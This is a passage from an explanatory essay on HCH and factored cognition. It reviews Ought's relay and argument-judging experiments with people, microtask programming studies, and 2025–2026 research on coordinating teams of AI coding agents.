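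A high-bandwidth root can be a limited kind of architect. In 15 minutes it can read a page of principles and a short report from each branch. If the design is nearly decomposable, the root can also read about the remaining conflicts. But anything it reads could be used to mislead it.

A low-bandwidth root couldn't read the library system's three principles all at once, because they come to 47 words. The summaries of the rules for renewals and reservations total 37 words. That fits under the upper limit, with one word left to ask whether the rules conflict, but it exceeds the limit that Christiano thought was safe. The root could have other nodes compare the rules a few words at a time and report "conflict" or "no conflict", but it would then be deciding what to do about a design whose ideas it had never seen together.

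Saunders noted that because the set of inputs is finite, somebody could write a table in advance of what the overseer would do with each one, and replace the overseer with it. A low-bandwidth overseer therefore can't accomplish any task that such a table can't, however many times the tree consults the table. Saunders concluded that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and AI would learn from that rather than by imitating people in the ordinary sense.

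The people who decide what goes into the table could spend years on it, talk to one another and appoint an architect, as Brooks advised. But they would be designing a general method for answering questions, and they would have to finish it before anyone asked for a lending system.

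## Experiments in which people with a few minutes each share one problem

Nobody can copy Hugh, but researchers have given groups of ordinary people one problem to share and a few minutes each to work on it. Ought ran the experiments closest to HCH. Software researchers, more interested in open-source projects than in AI, used a similar method to build small programs.

### Ten minutes on somebody else's puzzle

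Buck Shlegeris, a programmer interested in AI alignment, proposed a game after reading Christiano's posts. The first player gets a hard programming problem, works on it for ten minutes and passes everything to a new player, and this continues until someone solves it. Shlegeris wondered how much slower this would be than working alone, and how the slowdown would depend on turn length. He thought the game seemed hopeless with ten-second turns but fairly easy with two-week turns.

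Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a short program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players shared a code editor and a document for notes. A relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website can check.

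The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

That sounds worse than it was. Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, so even players who lost no time in handovers would have left some unsolved. Fifteen of the problems had at most five turns, or 50 minutes. Based on an interim count of 281 turns by Ought (2018), the other 25 had about an hour and a half each. At least 21 of those 25 remained unsolved, which is a poor result for that much work.

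Goldhaber and Evans described four relays in some detail:

| Problem | Turns | Working time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

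The first two times fall within the range for a person working alone. The last is more than four times the top of that range.

### A wrong line that 41 people missed

A pandigital step number contains all ten digits, and each digit differs from the next by one. The smallest is 9876543210, and the players had to count those below 10⁴⁰. Their program recorded which digits had appeared, but one line marked the first digit as missing. The players made substantial progress on the rest, but the faulty line was still there when the last of the 41 players finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought the problem was too large and complicated for anybody to find the fault easily in ten minutes.

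A small test would probably have exposed it. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start, so a program that leaves out the first digit should find none. The test takes seconds to run, but somebody has to think of it, and each player had only ten minutes to read the code, decide whether to trust it, and add something. Ought listed tests for each part of a problem among the strategies that had seemed to help.

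### Notes for the next player

The players invented ways to save one another reading time. They labelled notes with square brackets and struck out text that later players could skip. On a puzzle about prime numbers, the document became so messy that some players spent their turns tidying it and writing out the next steps. Ought also found it useful to restate the problem in simpler terms and to keep a list of tasks, marking which were ready and which still needed to be made concrete.

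One player recalled opening a ten-page document that described everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a task that made sense by itself. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. But fixing a bug often required understanding both the problem and the program.

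That is good evidence for Parnas's way of dividing work, since people can use a prime-number check without knowing how it works. But somebody had to understand enough of the puzzle to see that it needed such a check.

New players also tended to solve as much as they could in their own turn instead of making things easier for the next person. Ought reported that people usually took several turns to get a feel for helping the next person. Hugh could learn to do this before the tree starts.

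### Ought's caution, and two harsher views

Goldhaber and Evans hadn't made a rigorous comparison, so they concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay than alone. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so dividing the work might not be why a relay failed. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

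A participant gave Wentworth a much harsher account, saying that the shared document was mostly useless, people kept repeating work, and progress mostly didn't accumulate. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn, and the participant said it was usually the same person. Wentworth thought the official results basically agreed with this account.

They agree about the messy documents, but the Prize Strings players quickly built on one another's work and reached the answer. Still, with only four solved problems, one very good programmer could account for most of the successes.

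Shlegeris's example was a puzzle about cubes with rearranged digits, which he was 75 per cent confident of solving within five hours. Before anybody played, Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. If Shah also needed about five hours, the relay would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, more than five times as many as Ought's players took on all 40 problems. Shah's intuition was that a relay would never solve it unless one of its members could do so alone in ten minutes.

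Shah was more hopeful about a 45-minute puzzle. He thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer and explain the method to later players. This is close to what Wentworth's participant described. But most of Ought's puzzles were probably closer to 45-minute puzzles than five-hour ones, and the players still solved few of them. So Shah predicted how a relay would succeed better than how often it would. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

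### A chain with nobody in charge

The relay had no root, so it is weak evidence about the root in HCH. The first player received the question but had no special say in the answer. Nobody could delegate part of the problem, wait for the result and then continue their own reasoning. In HCH, the root still remembers why it asked each question when the answers come back.

The relay is a much better test of the version in which Ought brings in a new worker after every sub-question. It suggests those workers could spend much of their time reading one another's notes.

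The puzzles also had little need for an architect. Each has one correct answer, a number, and the website rejects any other, so no player had to judge whether the result was good. A library's lending system has no such check, so even solving all 40 puzzles wouldn't have shown that the players could design one.

### Ninety seconds per question

Ought was also testing trees of questions in late 2018. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions, about one a week. In six of them, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, generally with 90 seconds for each workspace. One person needs five to ten minutes to answer such a question, but a tree took at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

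Ought thought the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and more time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so it used a program instead. Ought also came to prefer limits on how much people could read and write over limits on their time, because having only 90 seconds made them frantic.

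In 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers to having them judge answers that experts had produced, because producing answers to interesting questions took extremely large trees (Ought, *What we do and why*, 2019). A judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, had read the whole review and each proposed an answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started another round, in which a new judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest.

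The trees became very large again. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for 42 sub-questions, and after more than two months they still hadn't answered the original question. Ought then had the experts agree to explore only one path through each tree.

Ought had expected players to discover good strategies as they tried to win. They came up with some interesting tactics, but many depended on the rules of this particular game. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend "concentrated time" on strategies, rather than intermittent time, and gave the job to its own employees. Brooks would have approved of this choice, which left the design of the method to a few people with plenty of time even though Ought hoped to divide thinking into small pieces.

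### Judging a film review in pieces

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

Each judge evaluated a single step without reading the review. Some decided whether the smaller claims were enough to establish the main one, and others decided whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. Ought combined the judgments of at least four people per step and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

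The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full argument and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 true claims. It was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a shorter argument with only quotations, and Ought couldn't show that the extra level helped.

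Even 69 per cent is probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. In HCH, copies of Hugh should disagree less, but they would also share his mistakes.

Under one setting, nine false claims passed, eight of them because judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the clues were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

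Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One of Ebert's paragraphs, about a woman who suffers a series of small insults, was favourable to the film when read as a whole, but no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. The coherence of a design is also hard to show by quoting parts of it. A node that reads a few rules from a lending system may see nothing wrong with them and still have no idea whether the system feels like one thing to its users.

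In this experiment, experts who had read everything chose the claims and divided the arguments, so it tested only whether people with a narrow view can check a division made by someone else. Even so, the experts' mistakes contributed substantially to eight of the 12 cases in which the method rejected a true claim.

Ought wanted to try deeper trees and whole collections of books. Its *Updates* page lists no later experiment of this kind with people, and the organisation turned to language models and Elicit, its AI research assistant. When somebody asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure."

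### Checkers and a drawing program

People with a few minutes each have had more success at writing software. LaToza, Towne and colleagues tested this with CrowdCode, a system they described in *Microtask Programming* (2014). It gives each worker a small task, such as writing part of a function (a piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result) or writing a test for it. A worker who runs out of time can leave a note in the code about what is missing, and CrowdCode turns the note into a task for somebody else. If a worker changes a function's inputs, CrowdCode creates tasks to update every place that uses the function.

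This flexibility matters because nobody can list all the tasks at the start. Programmers often discover they need a function only while writing another one. Earlier systems for dividing work among crowds followed a fixed sequence of steps, which suited jobs like proofreading better than programming.

Twelve people used CrowdCode for about an hour and a quarter each to program the rules of checkers. They completed 265 tasks and wrote 480 lines of code, but didn't finish.

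LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with an improved version, in an article also called *Microtask Programming*. Fourteen developers, in groups of six and eight, had five hours to write the central part of a drawing program and at most ten minutes for each task. They submitted 1,008 tasks, which took 44 hours of work, and produced 490 lines of code and 2,920 lines of tests. Neither group quite finished. The researchers had to change or add 13 lines in one program and about 100 in the other to make the programs pass their own tests.

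This is a far better result than the relay's, with the same time limit, but the work was slow. The developers wrote about 11 lines of code per hour and spent more than a third of their time reviewing one another's work. No programmer did the same job alone for comparison, but LaToza and colleagues didn't claim that small tasks were efficient. They wanted to attract people who would never spend days learning how a project works, and the developers submitted their first task after less than 15 minutes on average.

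### Who held the design

CrowdCode's workers had a plan to follow. In both studies, the researchers acted as the client, who was not subject to the ten-minute limit. Before the workers began, the researchers described the main functions and the types of data those functions would use. For the drawing program, they listed the inputs and outputs of four functions, briefly explained each function, and defined data types such as an element and a position.

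LaToza and colleagues had good reason not to let workers choose the data types. Choosing them well often requires understanding the whole program, which no worker did, and any change to them could force changes throughout the code. The researchers also recognised that this put a significant burden on the client, who had to specify everything precisely.

In these experiments, the client comes closest to a root that acts as architect. Four functions and a few data types fit on a page or two, and a good programmer who knows drawing programs might write them down in 15 minutes. A new kind of program would be harder, because the programmer would first have to discover what the functions should be.

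The plan for the drawing program hardly needed to change. One group altered the interfaces of its functions twice and the other never did. The study therefore gives little idea of how workers would cope with a bad plan. Smaller mistakes did cause trouble in the checkers study, where some people described a function with the wrong type of data. The people who had to write tests for it couldn't ask for a correction, so they used the wrong type too.

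The later version let workers report such problems, but they still interpreted the same description differently. One person wrote a function while another listed ways to test it, and neither knew what the other intended. One test for drawing a rectangle referred to the previous element, which mattered only for freehand lines. Another was supposed to check whether an element was "well-formed" but didn't define the term. Workers caught many of these conflicts when a test failed or somebody filed a report. The people who listed the tests didn't have to write them, so they asked for far too many, some of them redundant.

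Finding bugs was also hard to divide. In early work on CrowdCode, one search for a bug could involve several functions, but people kept changing those functions during the search. The researchers replaced these searches with a local method. A worker who suspects that another function is returning the wrong result writes down the correct result, and CrowdCode makes that a test for whoever works on the other function. This works if people agree on what the function should do, but it is less useful when the mistake is in the plan.

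A few minutes were enough to do some design inside a single function. One worker on the drawing program wrote the code for moving an element and left notes about lines, freehand drawing and rectangles. Another rearranged these cases, and a third filled them in. LaToza and colleagues noted that whoever first sketches a function may influence tens or hundreds of later tasks. This supports the idea that a root can shape a lot of work in a short time, at least when the work is as small as one function.

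In Collabode, an earlier system, an "original programmer" kept control of the whole program and wrote each task by hand. The programmer spent a lot of time answering questions and checking results, and still had trouble spotting subtle bugs. A root that supervised its nodes this closely would soon use up its 15 minutes.

Nobody in this line of research had yet asked the crowd to make the main plan for such a program. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), which describes a later version of the method, suggests that a crowd might design the initial data structures and make other high-level decisions for others to implement. It also acknowledges that the context a worker needs "is not zero". *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) still leaves larger and more complex projects to future work.

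### Keeping somebody on the project

Flash teams try to avoid losing context by keeping people on the project. Freelancers commit to a project for a fixed period, which can be one phase or the project's whole life. LaToza and colleagues note that such a team can use ordinary management, because the people who made a decision are still there when somebody questions it. But it can't use anyone who has only ten minutes to spare.

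They also suggested a compromise in which most workers come and go but a few become leaders. TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions, already lets experienced members manage how each task is created and run. In CrowdCode, the leaders would give feedback, share what they know, and find and settle conflicting design decisions. The researchers had designed CrowdCode so that nobody would need to know the whole program, yet these leaders would do much of what Brooks wanted from an architect. HCH could appoint a node to the same job, but the node would have to learn the design and settle its conflicts before its time ran out.

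## Teams of AI coding agents with a planner at the top

A language model can read a long book in ten minutes, while a person can barely get through ten pages of notes. Companies now run teams of coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, and these teams are the closest working systems to HCH. Anyone who can pay for it can start fifty copies of one model. The copies share the same general knowledge and habits, but each has only the information about the task that somebody gave it or that it found itself.

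### How close the copies come to HCH

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a team that follows HCH unusually closely. A lead agent receives the task and can start workers, each with a written subtask. Workers don't see the full task or each other's conversations, and each sends back a report when it finishes. The lead can later wake the same worker with its earlier conversation intact, much as a node in strong HCH can send a follow-up message.

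Most teams of agents still differ from HCH in several ways:

| | HCH | Teams of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| The top | The root works for minutes, or at most a day | The lead usually stays from start to finish |
| Shared work | Nodes pass on text and pointers | Agents edit the same files and can read one another's code |
| Checking | Nodes judge answers by reading them | Agents can run the program and its tests |
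| Depth | Many levels | Usually one level of workers |
| Labour | Free in the ideal version | Everything an agent reads or writes costs money |

Apart from the cost and the lack of depth, these differences favour the agents. A lead agent's success therefore doesn't show that a root could succeed, because the lead had the whole project to learn the design. When a team fails despite these advantages, HCH could well fail in the same way.

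The main limit on an agent is its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google has offered a window of a million tokens since 2024. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 750,000 words, or 200 times what a human root can read in 15 minutes. The lead agent of a coding team is therefore much closer to Brooks's architect than to the root of HCH in how much it can read, although models often use a long context poorly.

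### The dispute over multi-agent systems

In June 2025 two AI companies gave opposite advice about teams of AI agents. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan's example was a team of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The agent assigned the background misunderstands and makes scenery that belongs in Super Mario, and the agent assigned the bird makes one that doesn't look or move like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two.

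Yan argued that every action involves decisions that nobody writes down, and that agents that can't see each other's actions will make conflicting decisions. An interview on the same subject, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compares the problem to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as people pass it on. *Context Engineering* (2025), a blog post about the dispute, repeats the verdict that in 2025 agents working together produced only "fragile systems". Yan preferred a single agent that works through the whole task. If its history grows too long, another model can compress it into the key events and decisions, though Yan warned that this is hard to get right.

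Anthropic described its own team of agents in the same month, in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans how to answer a question and sends subagents to search different parts of the web at the same time. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that the team scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research tasks but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It also reports that the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using more tokens. Anthropic's article still persuaded the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had been sceptical of such systems.

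The companies disagreed less than it seems, because they were writing about different kinds of work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. Two agents writing parts of the same game can easily make conflicting choices, while two agents looking up facts about the same company may repeat each other's work but won't find conflicting facts.

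About ten months later, Cognition said that the situation had changed and that it now used a few multi-agent setups in Devin. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) summarizes the new rule as letting extra agents research or review, as long as only one writes. Anthropic, meanwhile, has extended the idea to programming with Claude Code, in which a main agent can hand parts of a job to subagents.

Cognition's new rule is close to Mills's surgical team. HCH can't copy that team for a large design because no node has time to do the surgeon's work.

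### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and about the same total amount of thinking, so each member of a team could do less thinking than a single agent. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, a coordinator divided the task and checked the results. The other two kinds let agents talk to each other, one with a coordinator and one without.

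| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis gained most from using several agents because they could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. In the video game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the list of materials to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting was needed.

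On average, the coordinator only made up for the harm that dividing the work had done. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, not the number of wrong answers. The gap in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, centralised teams on 54 per cent and single agents on 53 per cent. The coordinator was particularly good at preventing agents from leaving out facts that somebody had already established.

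Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This result held up best under the researchers' statistical checks. But it depends on holding the total amount of thinking fixed, and ideal HCH has no such limit. HCH would still suffer from bad divisions like the one in Minecraft.

Extra agents may at least save time, but how much depends on the task. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can make it at most

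1 / (1 − p + p/n)

times as fast, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If 80 per cent can run in parallel, 16 agents are at most four times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that the law did limit teams of agents, even when the researchers had assigned the tasks in advance. Work that had to happen in order gained almost nothing, much like Brooks's example of pregnancy.

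### Two agents and no architect

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents with neither agent in charge. The two agents had to add different features to the same program, and the benchmark included 652 such combinations. Each agent worked on its own copy of the files and could send messages, but it couldn't see the other's feature description or code. The features usually affected the same code, but they were compatible, because the researchers had written a version of each program that contained all of them. The agents succeeded if their changes could be merged and both features passed their tests.

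Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits, especially when an agent began by announcing a plan, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues distinguish agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build, and an architect is mainly needed for the latter.

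More communication might not have helped, either. The researchers reviewed 50 failures and found that in 42 per cent, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner didn't take this into account. In another 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Poor communication caused only the remaining 26 per cent.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Part of this fall may have occurred simply because each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. If every feature had kept the same chance of working, success would have dropped to 57 per cent with three agents and 47 with four. The actual fall was steeper, which suggests that the agents increasingly got in each other's way. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

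### One agent writes and the others explore

Samway and colleagues asked where a lead should use its helpers. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents receive a finished program that they can run but whose code they can't read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the two programs.

Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The extra agents helped most by exploring the original program before the team wrote any code. A lead that used helpers only for this, and then wrote and checked the program itself, scored as well as one that used them at every stage and cost half as much. The helpers could even run on a much cheaper model. But when cheap helpers wrote code for a strong lead to combine, the team did worse than the lead alone.

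Scores kept rising with up to sixteen explorers, the most tested. But with helpers who wrote or tested code, scores stopped improving after four. More writers split the program into more files, which the lead then had to fit together, and more testers found little that was new.

On a smaller benchmark, where each task comes with the file layout and an outline of every function, helpers were most useful for writing code. This fits Parnas's view that people can work separately once somebody has divided the program well. The lead on ProgramBench therefore had a harder job than handing out work, because it first had to decide how to divide the program.

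With the same cheap workers, replacing the weakest lead with a middling one raised scores by 20.9 per cent, and replacing the middling lead with the strongest raised them by another 15.4 per cent. The middling lead and its workers still scored 10.3 per cent below the strongest model working alone. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on web research, where strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. This makes sense if workers do most of the finding in research, while in programming the lead has to make all the parts fit together.

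Samway and colleagues also let the agents message one another while they worked, but this didn't improve scores. In the strongest teams, about 84 per cent of the messages went to the lead and 4 per cent passed between workers. Some leads could continue working while their helpers were busy. Without detailed instructions, these leads often acted on incomplete reports or finished before the helpers did. A root in HCH can't do either, because it is paused until the answers arrive.

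In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tried to apply the surgical team directly. A coordinator divides a small web application among specialists, who talk mostly to the coordinator, and then combines their work. These teams completed 84 per cent of the required functions in five applications, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an older system that gives agents fixed roles. In a separate comparison with Claude Code, the scores were 85.7 and 82.0 per cent, which is too close to mean much with five small applications. The coordinator also leaves the design and the programming to others, although the most important part of Mills's plan is that the surgeon does both.

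### Whole programs, and who designed them

Lyu and colleagues tested teams roughly as an ordinary customer would use them. They gave tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and either let one agent work alone or added a sentence that allowed it to delegate. On 30 random ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed from 76.2 to 77.4 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 79.5 to 84.2 per cent with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. They also made the work about three times as expensive, and a single agent did at least as well for the same money.

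Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because single agents stopped checking too soon. On a task to rebuild a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone stopped after passing 47 per cent of the tests, and with subagents it passed 77 per cent. But a single agent passed 75 per cent when given an extra one-sentence instruction to explore the original program thoroughly first. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent alone, and subagents added only two points. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork was therefore extra checking, which one agent can do by itself.

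The researchers then let some agents work for many hours. One task was to rebuild delta, a program that shows the differences between two files. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote 7,728 lines in one file, while a team split its code across 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. The team was instructed to divide the work into modules, but giving a single agent the same advice closed at most a quarter of the gap.

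A project can be split into more files and still be divided badly. In another test, a lead agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of which functions were running. No agent had the job of providing this access, so none did. This omission explains 69 of the 76 tests that a single agent passed and the team failed. Each setup was run only once, but this is a clear case of Parnas's problem, because the work was divided into the obvious pieces and the difficulty lay in the connection between the libraries and the core.

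A lead can also break a program that it knows well. While rebuilding a compiler, one lead added a check that accidentally rejected every line that imports another file. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs that couldn't reveal the fault. Single agents made this kind of mistake too, but teams made it more often and with worse results. Two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

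Some companies have tried much larger projects. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the language C. Lyu and colleagues report that it came to 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel. No agent planned the work. Each picked whatever looked like the next obvious problem and left a short text file telling the others it had taken it. This went well while there were many separate faults to fix. When the agents turned to the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, so that different agents could look for faults in different places.

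Carlini also gave some agents ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicate code and criticising the design. Carlini judged the code reasonable but well below what an expert would write, and reported that new features often broke old ones.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described an experiment in January 2026 that also began without a planner. The agents had equal rank and coordinated through a shared file, and they tended to avoid hard problems and make small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners and workers. The planners explored the code, wrote tasks and could appoint more planners for particular areas. Workers finished their own tasks without considering the whole project, and another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor used this arrangement to build a web browser. This team resembles HCH more closely than the others do because its planners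 could appoint other planners, though they could also read any of the code.

In all of these projects, people outside the team had already done most of what Brooks called architecture. C has a published standard, and the agents could check their results against GCC's. Public standards specify how a browser should display a page, and every ProgramBench task comes with a finished program to imitate. The agents mainly had to decide how their programs would work internally, which Brooks left to implementers. So these projects give some evidence that teams can build large programs, but almost none that they can invent a coherent set of ideas for users.

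### Who tests the assembled system

Srinivasan and Matthews had their teams of agents write a program that chooses which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, and nobody had chosen between them in advance, so the agents had to. A project manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't talk to one another. Apart from the shared files, this setup is weak HCH with one level below the root.

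The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for programs written by a single copy. With Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so the gap didn't reliably grow or shrink with better models.

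On the sepsis task, averaged over the models, having the manager write a safety specification raised the share of caught cases by about 15 points. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification alone gave uneven results, and doing both was the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

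The two measures seem to have worked differently. Teams with a responsible coder were more likely to run the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. The specification didn't lead to more testing, and probably just made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap, because a coder who never runs the whole program has few concerns to report.

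A root could use the same remedy for coherence. But the responsible coder could run the assembled program on hundreds of patient records, and a node that looks after a lending system would need something similar, such as a working model with imaginary members.

### Starting again with an empty memory

Players in Ought's relay lost much of their time to reading other people's notes, but Lyu and colleagues found that losing its memory can help a coding agent. Agents that work for a long time sometimes keep making small changes to the same code with little improvement, a problem known as context rot. The researchers took programs that single agents had been writing for 8 to 12 hours. In some runs the same agent carried on, with software that shortened its history when necessary. In others, a new agent took over at the start and every three hours after that, each time with the existing files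 and an empty conversation.

The new agents were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were close in five. The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the agent that kept its memory spent its first hour on the colouring of code, the only unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later it passed the same tests as before. The new agents read the notes and the manual, tried the program's options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

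Naur would have expected newcomers to do worse, because they lack the theory of the program. Unusually, these newcomers could compare every part of their program with the original. They could also read thousands of lines of code in minutes and had three hours to use what they learned. The result suggests that a fresh node can be useful if it can hold much of the design. It is less encouraging for a node that can read only a page or two.

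### A root that never reads the whole text

Another way to handle a long text is to keep it out of the model's context. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab store the text as data in a programming environment. The model at the top receives the question and writes short programs that display a passage, search for a word or cut the text into pieces. It can also call another copy of a model on any piece and store the answer without reading it. The top model is very similar to a root with pointers, except that it can also run programs on text it hasn't seen.

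*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a version in which a model opens a separate context for each subproblem, and only the answer returns to the context above. The running copy can access only its own context. This is almost exactly weak HCH, with a language model in place of Hugh.

Suppose a company has ten million words of e-mail and wants to know how many messages complain about late deliveries. The root can cut the text into 2,000 pieces of 5,000 words, have a copy count the complaints in each, and have a program add up the counts. The root then learns the total without reading any of the messages.

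It is much harder to find out whether any two messages contradict each other. Checking every pair of pieces takes

2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000

calls, about a thousand times as many as counting the complaints. Checking a design for coherence is more like looking for contradictions, because any two rules may affect each other. The root can save most of these calls by searching for a subject and sending all the matching passages to one copy, but a search for "due date" would miss a rule that uses other words for it.
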